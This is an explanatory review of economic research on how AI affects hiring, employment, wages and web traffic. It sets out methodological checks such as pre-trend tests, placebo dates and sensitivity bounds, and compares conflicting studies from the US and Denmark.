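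In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) built a model of this kind for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used data from before the spread of language models to estimate how much employers valued ability, what each job would cost each worker, and how well cover letters revealed ability. They then recalculated who would get each job if the letters revealed nothing about ability. In this simulated market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, because able workers tend to have higher costs and employers have little except price to judge by. The share of jobs filled falls by 1.5% and wages fall by 5%.

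The simulation isolates the loss of information from letters and leaves out other effects of AI, such as changes in how fast freelancers work. It also assumes a larger loss than occurred on the platform, where tailoring kept about half of its link with callbacks. This may be why Cui and colleagues saw no change in winning bids or in the share of jobs filled, though a 1.5% fall in hiring would be hard to detect anyway. The studies also differ on how well employers can replace the lost information. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers who rely on them would often choose the wrong person. The share of jobs that freelancers completed successfully did not fall after the tool's launch, which is some evidence against a large drop in quality, although some of the completed jobs may have been done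 poorly.

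## Testing whether an estimate can be believed

A relative fall of 4 points in exposed occupations could be an effect of AI, a delayed effect of the pandemic, or chance. No test can fully settle this, because parallel trends is an assumption about what would have happened without AI. But researchers can look for signs that it is wrong, and a reviewer would usually check for them in this order:

| Check | What failure looks like |
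|---|---|
| Pre-trends | The groups were already diverging before the release |
| Placebo date | A made-up release date also produces an "effect" |
| Placebo outcome | Something the system could not affect changes too |
| Other comparison groups | Another reasonable group gives a very different answer |
| Few treated groups | The result is no longer significant when each country or occupation counts once |
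| Number of outcomes | One outcome out of many is significant |

### Exposed jobs before ChatGPT

In an event study, the estimates for periods before the release should be close to zero, because the system did not exist yet. Many studies of AI and jobs use ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the treatment. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that estimates based on this date fail the check. They used monthly US unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025, broken down by state and 22 broad occupation groups. They divided claims by employment to get each group's unemployment risk, roughly the chance that a worker is claiming benefits. They measured exposure with the Eloundou scores, which average 0.07 for construction and 0.74 for computing and mathematical jobs.

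Unemployment risk is usually much lower in occupations exposed to AI, but this advantage had shrunk by 2023 and was gone in some later quarters. Risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and levelled off after it. The timing was the same with other exposure scores, including one based on use of Claude. An analyst who compared only the averages before and after the release would miss this timing and might blame ChatGPT.

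The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. In a regression that assumes interest rates affect exposed and unexposed occupations equally, ChatGPT's release appears to have raised unemployment risk by about 82% in a fully exposed occupation relative to an unexposed one. When Frank and colleagues allowed the effect of interest rates to differ with exposure, the increase disappeared. They do not conclude that interest rates were the cause. The technology industry's pandemic hiring boom was also ending, and a tax change had made software developers more expensive to employ. Interest rates were above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so the regression can barely separate the effect of higher rates from the effect of the release.

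The paper also uses an algorithm to find dates when unemployment risk shifted. It found a shift in April 2022 at every level of exposure and none at ChatGPT's release. The second result is weak evidence, because the algorithm required at least 12 months between shifts and so could not have reported both dates.

Unemployment risk in exposed occupations was already rising before ChatGPT's release, which casts doubt on any estimate that dates the treatment to November 2022 without accounting for the earlier rise. AI may still have done harm later, because risk levelled off after the release but might have fallen again without AI. Benefit claims also miss many graduates who never found a first job, and broad occupation groups can hide losses in particular jobs. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk in computing jobs did rise after the release.

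### Why passing a pre-trend test proves little

A pre-trend test assumes that the groups were not diverging before the release and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong, so diverging groups can easily pass when the data are noisy. Suppose employment in exposed occupations is drifting down by 2 points a quarter relative to other occupations, for reasons unrelated to AI, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. A test on one quarter before the release will detect the drift only about half the time. In the first quarter after the release, the drift produces a false effect of −2 points, which is also significant about half the time, although a 5% test is supposed to raise a false alarm only one time in twenty. After a year, the false effect has grown to −8 points.

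Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* examined 12 papers from leading economics journals. A steady drift that the papers' tests would have detected 80% of the time would often have produced a bias about as large as the reported effect. In the worst case, with a drift that the test would detect half the time, a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

Keeping only the studies that pass a test for earlier drift can make the bias worse. Every estimate in an event study is relative to the last period before the release. If employment in exposed occupations happened to be high in that period, this hides an earlier downward drift and exaggerates the later fall. In one case, Roth found that keeping only the studies that passed roughly doubled the bias in the first period after treatment. Researchers should therefore report how large a drift their test could have missed.

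### How large a violation would overturn the result

Instead of assuming that parallel trends holds exactly, Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, limit how badly it can fail after the treatment, based on how badly it failed before. Let δ(t) be the gap that would have opened between the groups by period t without the treatment. The bound, as set out in moderndid's *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*, a software guide, is:

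|δ(t+1) − δ(t)| ≤ M × (largest such change before the treatment)

Suppose the estimated effect in the first quarter after a release is −8%, and the largest deviation between consecutive quarters before it was 2%. Leaving sampling error aside:

| M | Largest deviation allowed | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8% |
| 1 | 2 points | −10% to −6% |
| 3 | 6 points | −14% to −2% |
| 4 | 8 points | −16% to 0% |

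The effect keeps its sign until the later deviation is four times as large as the worst earlier one. This "breakdown value" of 4 applies only to the first quarter, because deviations can add up from quarter to quarter. If the estimate for the fourth quarter is −8%, a deviation of 2 points per quarter is enough to explain all of it, so the breakdown value is 1.

Sampling error lowers the breakdown value. HonestDiD, Rambachan and Roth's software, includes an example on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. In the first year after some states expanded Medicaid, the 95% interval for the rise in insurance coverage is 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points with M = 1 and −0.1 to 8.8 points with M = 2, so the result stops being significant at about M = 2.

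Whether a breakdown value of 4 is reassuring depends on the period. If the earlier data come from calm years and the release coincides with the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades, a deviation four times as large as any in those data is quite possible. If the earlier data include the spring of 2020, even M = 1 may allow almost any effect. When the main worry is a steady drift, researchers can instead assume that the drift would have continued in a straight line and calculate how sharply the line would have to bend to overturn the result.

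### Placebo dates, placebo outcomes and other comparisons

In a placebo-date test, researchers discard all data from after the real release and pretend that the release happened earlier. An apparent effect at the fake date suggests that something other than the release is making the groups diverge. The choice of date matters because a fake release in 2018 would not reveal a problem that began in 2022, but one in April 2022, with data ending that October, probably would.

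A placebo outcome should be affected by the same confounders as the real outcome, but not by AI. Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to study graduates' first jobs. Compared with earlier classes, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were under-represented in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI, but not in the least exposed tenth. The shortfall began before ChatGPT was released, and when the researchers sorted jobs by salary instead of exposure, they found a similar shortfall in better-paid jobs. A general decline in professional hiring would explain both patterns without any effect of AI.

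Another of their results failed a simple check. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs seemed to take longer to find work than their classmates, whereas such graduates in earlier classes had been faster. But the job records ended in December 2024, so the researchers had followed the recent classes for less time. When they followed every class for the same length of time, the reversal disappeared.

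It also helps to use two comparison groups that are likely to bias the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose employment falls by 5% in exposed occupations, by 4% in a group that is more sensitive to interest rates than those occupations, and by 1% in a group that is less sensitive. If employment in exposed occupations would have fallen by between 1% and 4% without AI, then AI reduced it by 1 to 4 percentage points. If the two comparisons give estimates with opposite signs, researchers cannot tell from them whether AI helped or harmed.

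### When only a few groups are treated

In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a treatment with no effect, using 100 untreated units and a standard test that should falsely detect an effect 5% of the time.

| Treated units | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 15% |

The usual standard error estimates random variation among treated units from the differences between them. With only one treated unit there are no differences, so the formula treats the random variation in that unit's outcome as zero.

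Italy's ChatGPT ban affected tens of thousands of developers but only one country. Anything else that happened in Italy that April affected all of them, so they are not tens of thousands of independent observations. Researchers using synthetic controls treat each comparison country as though it had imposed the ban and check whether Italy still shows the largest change, but this test helps only if there are many comparison countries. With three, Italy has a one in four chance of showing the largest change by luck, so the test cannot reach the 5% level, which requires at least 19 comparison countries.

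Other methods estimate Italy's random variation from that of the comparison countries or from Italy's own past. Alvarez and colleagues explain that the first approach assumes limits on how the variation can differ between countries, while the second typically needs a long and stable history. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) relaxes the first approach's assumption but does not remove it.

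The same problem affects the regressions on interest rates and ChatGPT. They cover every state and month, but exposure varies only across 22 occupation groups. Frank and colleagues allow for shared shocks within states and within months, but a lasting shock to computing jobs would affect all states for many months. Their standard errors are therefore probably too small.

### Many outcomes, one significant result

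The risk of at least one false positive is about one in three with the eight estimates in the first study of the Italian ban, and rises to 64% with 20 independent outcomes. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of those eight estimates would need a p-value below about 0.6%. This is stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated. The number of tests must also include the time windows, exposure indices and comparison groups that the researchers tried but did not publish, which a reader usually cannot know.

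### Reading a null result

"No significant effect" can describe very different results, so researchers should report which effects the confidence interval excludes.

| Estimated effect on employment | 95% interval | What the study excludes |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | −3% to +1% | A fall of more than 3% |
| −1% | −21% to +19% | Only very large changes |

A null result would reassure someone worried about a 10% fall in employment only if it ruled out a fall that large. Chen and Stratton reported that their null result ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff.

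Low use can make a null result look more reassuring than it is. If only a tenth of the people with access to a system use it, an average effect of −3% across everyone with access is compatible with an effect of −30% on users. Even a large study may be unable to rule out a doubling of a rare harm.

### Do experiments find larger effects?

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) combined the results of 45 studies and found that using generative AI for a task raised productivity by 17% on average. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency to publish only significant results, reduced the estimate to 7% with one method but left it at 17% with another, which Coupé and Wu prefer.

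They also found some evidence of larger effects in experiments than in quasi-experiments, but only when they measured effects as correlations between AI use and productivity. The difference was about 0.08, which is large compared with the overall average of about 0.1. When they measured effects as percentage gains, the gains were 1 percentage point smaller in experiments, but this difference was not significant, and its interval ran from about 15 points smaller to 13 points larger.

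One explanation is that experimenters choose tasks that suit AI and make sure people use it, while quasi-experiments include many people who ignore it. If so, percentage gains should also be larger in experiments. The percentage data show no sign of this, but their interval is too wide to rule it out. However, a review cited by Frank and colleagues reports gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in the field.

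Differences in noise fit the pattern better. The same percentage gain produces a weaker correlation when output varies a lot for other reasons. If half of a group uses AI and gains 17%, the correlation is about 0.17 when the standard deviation of output is half the average. It is only 0.03 when the standard deviation is nearly three times the average, as it was for the weekly contributions of Italian developers. Experiments often give everyone the same task, which reduces this variation. The set of studies may also matter. Coupé and Wu had 1,934 estimates for the correlations but only 1,161 for the percentages, and only eight of the 41 studies with percentage data were quasi-experiments. The gap is therefore poor evidence that quasi-experiments underestimate the gains from AI.

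### What preregistration and shared data can fix

Preregistration makes it harder to test 20 outcomes and report only one, and it leaves a record of studies that were never published. It is less useful when the outcome data already exist, since readers cannot verify that the researchers had not looked at them. It also does not fix a poor comparison. Researchers who preregistered a study and dated the treatment to November 2022 would still have mistaken the earlier decline for an effect of ChatGPT.

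With shared data and code, other researchers can find mistakes and try a different comparison group, as someone needs to do for the conflicting studies of the Italian ban. But they cannot recover information that was never collected, such as data on graduates without a LinkedIn profile. Companies also own much of the data on AI and work. Frank and colleagues plan to publish their code, and the unemployment records are public, but anyone who wants to check the results for graduates will have to request or buy the profiles from the company that supplied them.

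## Measuring effects on employment and wages

None of the main studies published by late 2026 finds that AI has caused widespread job losses. Several do find that employers are hiring fewer young people into occupations highly exposed to AI, but researchers disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI. Some of the studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, and others compare firms or workers that adopted AI with those that did not.

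### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which was first released in 2025 and revised in August 2026. The study uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts occupations into fifths by their Eloundou scores.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, so there was no broad displacement.

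The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not in the second.

The paper presents these results as descriptive and explicitly does not claim to estimate a causal effect of AI. One reason is that the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes considerably after adjusting for other features of the occupations. The table shows this gap for workers aged 22–25.

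| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but the adjustment may not be appropriate. If the pandemic damaged graduates' schooling, education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is better. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The data can't narrow this range much because few occupations differ in exposure but have similar levels of education. In the least exposed fifth, graduates make up at most 35% of any occupation.

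The adjustment for remote work is also in dispute. Using online profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and the hiring of juniors disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on the ADP data and found that the link with AI remained while the link with remote work shrank. The difference in data probably explains the disagreement.

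The groups were also diverging before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues found in unemployment claims. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and then fell about another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a pandemic boom should have brought employment back to its old level and no lower. That is reasonable, but the relative decline averaged roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. The case for an effect of AI therefore depends on the assumption that the earlier decline would have stopped on its own at about the time ChatGPT came out.

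The 19% may not apply to the whole country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Both sources show a similar gap, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains some of the difference, but young people may also have found jobs at firms outside the ADP sample.

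Other data are similarly mixed. The ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that in Germany, employment fell among career starters in exposed occupations but was stable overall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites two American studies. Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of this decline may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis, however, found that employment grew more in sectors with higher exposure.

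### The dispute over interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that higher interest rates caused most of the decline in young workers' jobs. Job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Among young software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline on record when they wrote had happened by June 2023. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot by then, because OpenAI did not offer a version for companies until that August. Postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations also fell roughly in parallel, whereas one would expect junior postings to fall more if AI were replacing juniors.

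To explain why employment fell mainly among the young, Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers of every age from 22 to 65. If employers neither hire nor lay off anyone for a year, the group aged 22–25 shrinks by a quarter, because its oldest members turn 26 and no 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size, because younger colleagues replace those who age out. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a loss of entry-level jobs.

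Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). They used published estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They also split occupations into a more rate-sensitive half and a less rate-sensitive half, and found that young workers in exposed occupations fell behind in both.

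This answers the objection only in part. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020, don't distinguish workers by age, and mostly reflect how interest rates affect the production of goods. They may be a poor guide to how the 2022 increases affected software companies that had relied on cheap capital.

In the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But the ageing argument could explain this too. If employers permanently cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by 20% in 2022, and everyone enters at 22, the group aged 22–25 would be 5% smaller after one year, 10% smaller after two and 20% smaller after four, and then stop shrinking. The gap could therefore widen until 2026 without any further fall in hiring, as long as hiring stayed low. Interest rates explain continued low hiring less well once they have started to come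 down.

In its February reply, the team also concedes that other factors probably explain at least part of the decline before 2024. When they compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm at once, the decline became significant only in 2024. The two sides therefore disagree less about 2022 and 2023 than about what has happened since.

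The within-firm estimates have become less reliable. In the November 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) led with a within-firm decline of 16%. For the 2026 revision, they improved how they match job codes and filled in missing ones, and the estimate for June 2026 is about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the next. If they select firms as strictly as in the first release, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is about 5% and no longer significant. The revision's headline figure is 19%, but it uses a simpler measure than the earlier 16%. On that simpler measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The within-firm comparison, which best accounts for shocks to whole firms, now gives a smaller effect than before.

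### Danish workers who use chatbots

Unlike exposure scores, Danish data show who uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after the tools arrived, and did the same for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

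Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours and could exclude average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or among those who reported large productivity gains. Unlike the ADP study, this study is meant to estimate causal effects, on the assumption that adopters and similar non-adopters would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

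The paper also tests whether AI adoption explains the loss of entry-level jobs. Denmark has seen a similar decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. But comparing workplaces would miss any effect that reaches all of them. For example, employers without chatbots might also hire fewer juniors because they expect to need fewer.

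Chatbot use also differed less between the workplaces than their policies might suggest. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, and active promotion nearly doubled this share. Promotion therefore led about another 40% of workers to start using chatbots. If the policy's effect comes entirely from workers' own use, a limit of 2% on its average effect across all workers is consistent with an effect of up to about 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5% on those who started because of it.

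Work changed in ways that payroll records don't show. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active policies said they had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other work, which may be why their recorded hours didn't fall. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but people often change occupation because they have been offered better pay, so chatbots may not have caused the difference.

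American job postings also suggest that the tasks within jobs are changing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scores the tasks in 9.4 million postings from 2021 to mid-2025 by their exposure to AI. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023 onward, the paper attributes 52% of the decline to employers posting fewer highly exposed jobs and 39% to changes in the tasks within similar jobs. A study that gives each occupation a fixed exposure score misses these changes in tasks.

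### Small Danish firms that adopted early

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, reached a less reassuring result. It compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. The adopters were larger and employed more people in exposed occupations, so the team estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far the firm later departed from it. For example, a firm that had 50 employees at the end of 2022 and had been adding two a year would have 56 by the end of 2025 if it stayed on trend. If it still has 50, it is 11% below trend, even though it has not cut any jobs.

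By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen about 11% further below trend than at non-adopters. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents (the number of staff if everyone worked full time). Employment at these firms was about 15% below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The smaller firms hired fewer people but did not lay more off. Across all adopters, employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in the rest. Wages did not respond to adoption.

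Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, since a firm's use of AI and its employment probably both follow from its wider strategy. The method is another reason for caution, because 2021 and 2022 were unusual years. If adopters had grown unusually fast in the recovery from the pandemic, they would have fallen behind that pace later even without AI. An error of less than 4 percentage points a year in their expected growth, relative to non-adopters, would produce the whole 11% shortfall in three years. Adopters and non-adopters tracked their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is only weak evidence that the trends were right, because the team fitted them to those same years. The larger shortfall in exposed occupations suggests a role for AI, although some of these occupations also had a hiring boom in those years.

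The study also estimates how much of the decline in exposed industries is due to adoption. Suppose employment in an exposed industry falls 4 points further than in other industries. Part of this gap could come from adopters shrinking more than their competitors, and the rest from all firms in the industry shrinking, whether they use AI or not. In the Danish data, adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the gap, or 1 of the 4 points in this example. A study that compared industries by exposure and attributed the entire difference to adoption would overstate adoption's effect about fourfold. AI may still have caused some of the other three quarters, since it can also affect firms that don't use it, for instance when their customers use a chatbot instead of buying their services.

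This study would be hard to repeat for firms that adopted AI later. The share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues think the firms still without AI in 2025 are no longer a credible comparison. The best evidence will therefore be about older systems, in this case the chatbots of 2023, as at the software company where few developers still avoided AI.

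### When someone else decides the timing

Both Danish studies have to account for employers and workers choosing whether to adopt AI. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) try to avoid this problem by studying foreign affiliates, such as the Polish subsidiary of an American company. If the parent company adopts AI, the subsidiary often does too, for reasons that have little to do with demand in Poland. The wider company's adoption can then serve as an instrument for the subsidiary's adoption, much as access to Fable 5 served as an instrument for its use. They compare these subsidiaries with similar affiliates of companies that haven't adopted AI.

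The data cover 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records in 41 countries. The junior share of the workforce fell at affiliates of adopting companies, mainly because they employed more senior people. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell by 3%. In an office with 50 juniors and 50 seniors, these changes would slightly increase total staff and lower the junior share from 50% to 47.6%. Senior growth would account for about two thirds of that fall.

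Chandar and Klein Teeselink attribute the shift towards senior staff to AI adoption, but describe the evidence of growth in total employment and productivity as only suggestive. The instrument works if the parent's adoption affects the subsidiary only through AI. This assumption could fail if companies that adopt AI are also moving senior work abroad, or are doing well and expanding everywhere. The study also infers adoption from job advertisements that mention generative AI, which tends to pick out companies that are hiring.

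Another natural experiment uses the dates on which companies review their software. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of American programmers. Firms set their review cycles in advance, so some had a chance to buy GitHub Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their need for programmers. Among firms that adopted it because of a review, quarterly technical hiring was 29% lower after a year, and the decline was largest in junior roles that consist mostly of coding. Raymond and Dillon call this a causal effect, and the review dates give them a better basis for doing so than most studies have. A simple comparison of early adopters with other firms would have been misleading, because early adopters were already hiring more before Copilot existed. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but it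 is not obvious that a finding of reduced hiring would help Microsoft sell Copilot.

They found no effect on the total number of technical staff, but a fall in hiring changes that total slowly. If a firm normally hires 3% of its technical staff each quarter, a 29% cut in hiring lowers their number by only 0.9% a quarter, or about 3.5% over a year, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Junior hiring could likewise have fallen at the firms that adopted AI tools in Chen and Stratton's study, even though they found no significant change in total staff.

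### Growth at firms that pay for AI

*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports the most optimistic result. It combines spending records from the corporate card company Ramp with employment data from the data vendor Revelio Labs, covering more than 21,000 American firms. Headcount at firms that adopted AI grew by 10.2% over the next two years relative to other firms, and entry-level headcount at the heaviest spenders grew by 12%. Only the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in their first three months grew more than other firms, while the rest saw no significant change.

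The title goes well beyond this evidence. Adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture capital before they adopted AI. A start-up that has just raised $20 million will probably hire people and buy AI subscriptions in the same year, and it would have hired most of them without the subscriptions. Sorting adopters by early spending makes this selection problem worse, because firms that are about to expand have more reason to spend heavily. Kharazian argues that the delay of 6 to 12 months before headcount rises reflects the time firms need to learn to use AI, but recruiting after a funding round also takes months. Ramp and Revelio have a commercial interest in showing that their data is useful. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the selection problem would remain even without that interest.

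Share prices provide another way to measure firms' exposure. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) estimates how exposed 1,784 listed companies are to growth in the use of AI agents, and finds that more exposed firms later had slower growth in job postings. But investors may expect AI to take customers from some of these firms, and a firm that is losing customers hires less whether or not it uses agents.

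### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI had closed off many entry-level jobs, one might expect unemployment among graduates to rise. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey. It focused on June, July and August, when graduates' unemployment is normally almost 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year, and compared 2026 with the previous four years.

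Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among graduates aged 22–25 did not rise significantly, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which added nearly 2 points to the unemployment rate. They call their analysis descriptive. Comparing 2026 with 2022–2025 also tests only for a recent deterioration. If AI had already made it harder for graduates to find work by 2024, the baseline would include part of that harm.

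### Which results conflict

| Study | Comparison | Period | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment | −19% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces with and without chatbot adoption | To December 2024 | Earnings and hours | No effect above 2% |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 and firms without AI | To late 2025 | Employment relative to trend | −11% |
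| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Foreign affiliates of adopting and other companies | Five years, according to press coverage | Junior share of staff | Lower, mainly because senior staff grew |
| Raymond and Dillon | Firms with earlier and later software reviews | One year after adoption | Technical hiring | −29% |
| Kharazian | US firms that pay for AI and firms that don't | Two years after adoption | Headcount | +10% |
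| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | Summer 2026 and the previous four years | Unemployment | No significant rise |

Some of these results only appear to conflict. When a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but the graduate is still employed, so the 19% gap is compatible with normal graduate unemployment. The gap is also relative, and part of it comes from growth in less exposed occupations. The junior share of a workforce can fall while the number of juniors hardly changes, so the results from 41 countries don't show that AI has removed many junior jobs.

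The disagreement between the two Danish studies is harder to explain. Bonin and colleagues find that adopters' employment was about 6% below trend at the end of 2024, while Humlum and Vestergaard find no difference in employment between workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't. One possible reason is that many workplaces may have begun encouraging chatbots only in 2024. Bonin and colleagues' use of trends may matter more. Suppose adopters grew by 3% a year before 2023, non-adopters did not grow, and neither group grew afterwards. An ordinary difference-in-differences finds no effect, because both groups changed equally after 2022. A comparison with earlier trends finds adopters falling behind their trend by 3% a year. Which answer is right depends on whether the adopters' growth would have continued without adoption. Both teams use Danish registers that record individual employers,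 so they could test whether the use of trends explains the disagreement by running both analyses on the same firms.

The American spending data and the Danish central bank's data show changes in opposite directions. Entry-level staff grew by 12% at the Ramp customers that spent most on AI, whereas the number of recently hired workers at Danish firms that adopted it fell well below trend. Perhaps AI helps American start-ups grow and lets small Danish firms manage with fewer people. But selection could also produce both results, if the American firms adopted AI when they were about to expand and the Danish firms did so as a period of fast growth was ending. Neither study is a good basis for a general claim about AI's effect on employment. The evidence from software reviews and foreign affiliates gives better reason to think that adoption itself changes hiring, and in both cases it suggests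 a shift from junior to senior staff.

The studies largely agree on pay. Neither Danish study found an effect on wages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed occupations, although their data omit bonuses and shares. These results don't show that demand for these workers is unchanged, because employers rarely cut current employees' pay and can much more easily leave a junior post empty. Average pay can also rise when firms hire fewer beginners, because beginners earn the least. Among people who stayed in the same job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that real base pay had grown somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, though this was true of workers of all ages and the difference was small compared with the gap in young workers' employment.

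## Measuring effects on websites, news and public participation

Websites count their visitors every day, so AI's effect on them should be easier to measure than its effect on jobs. The best-studied case is Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that usually appear at the top of its search results. Publishers say these answers keep readers from visiting the pages that supplied the information, while Google says the links in them send readers to useful websites.

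Google began testing AI Overviews on some American searches on 22 March 2024 and gave them to all American users in mid-May. On 15 August it launched them in the UK, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil. Three studies of the feature used different comparisons, and their results seem to conflict. One found a small loss of visits, another a gain in comments, and the third a large loss of clicks.

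### Wikipedia in other languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied Wikipedia, which publishes daily views for each article but not the countries of its readers, so they used language as a proxy for country. They counted the English edition as treated because many of its readers are American, and compared its articles with the same articles in languages whose speakers mostly did not have AI overviews yet. Comparing versions of the same article removes much of the variation in public interest. For example, when an actor dies, views of the actor's page rise in every language.

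The October 2026 version of the study compares about 500,000 English articles with their German and French versions. It estimates that visits from search fell by 5.45% in one comparison and 4.82% in the other. The April 2026 version estimated a loss of about 15%, which other researchers still cite, but it counted all page views instead of only visits from search. It also compared a smaller set of 52,262 English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions.

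The April estimate also depended heavily on the choice of scale. The table gives average daily views per article in the April data, with the four other languages weighted by their number of articles.

| | Before 22 March 2024 | After | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Other languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

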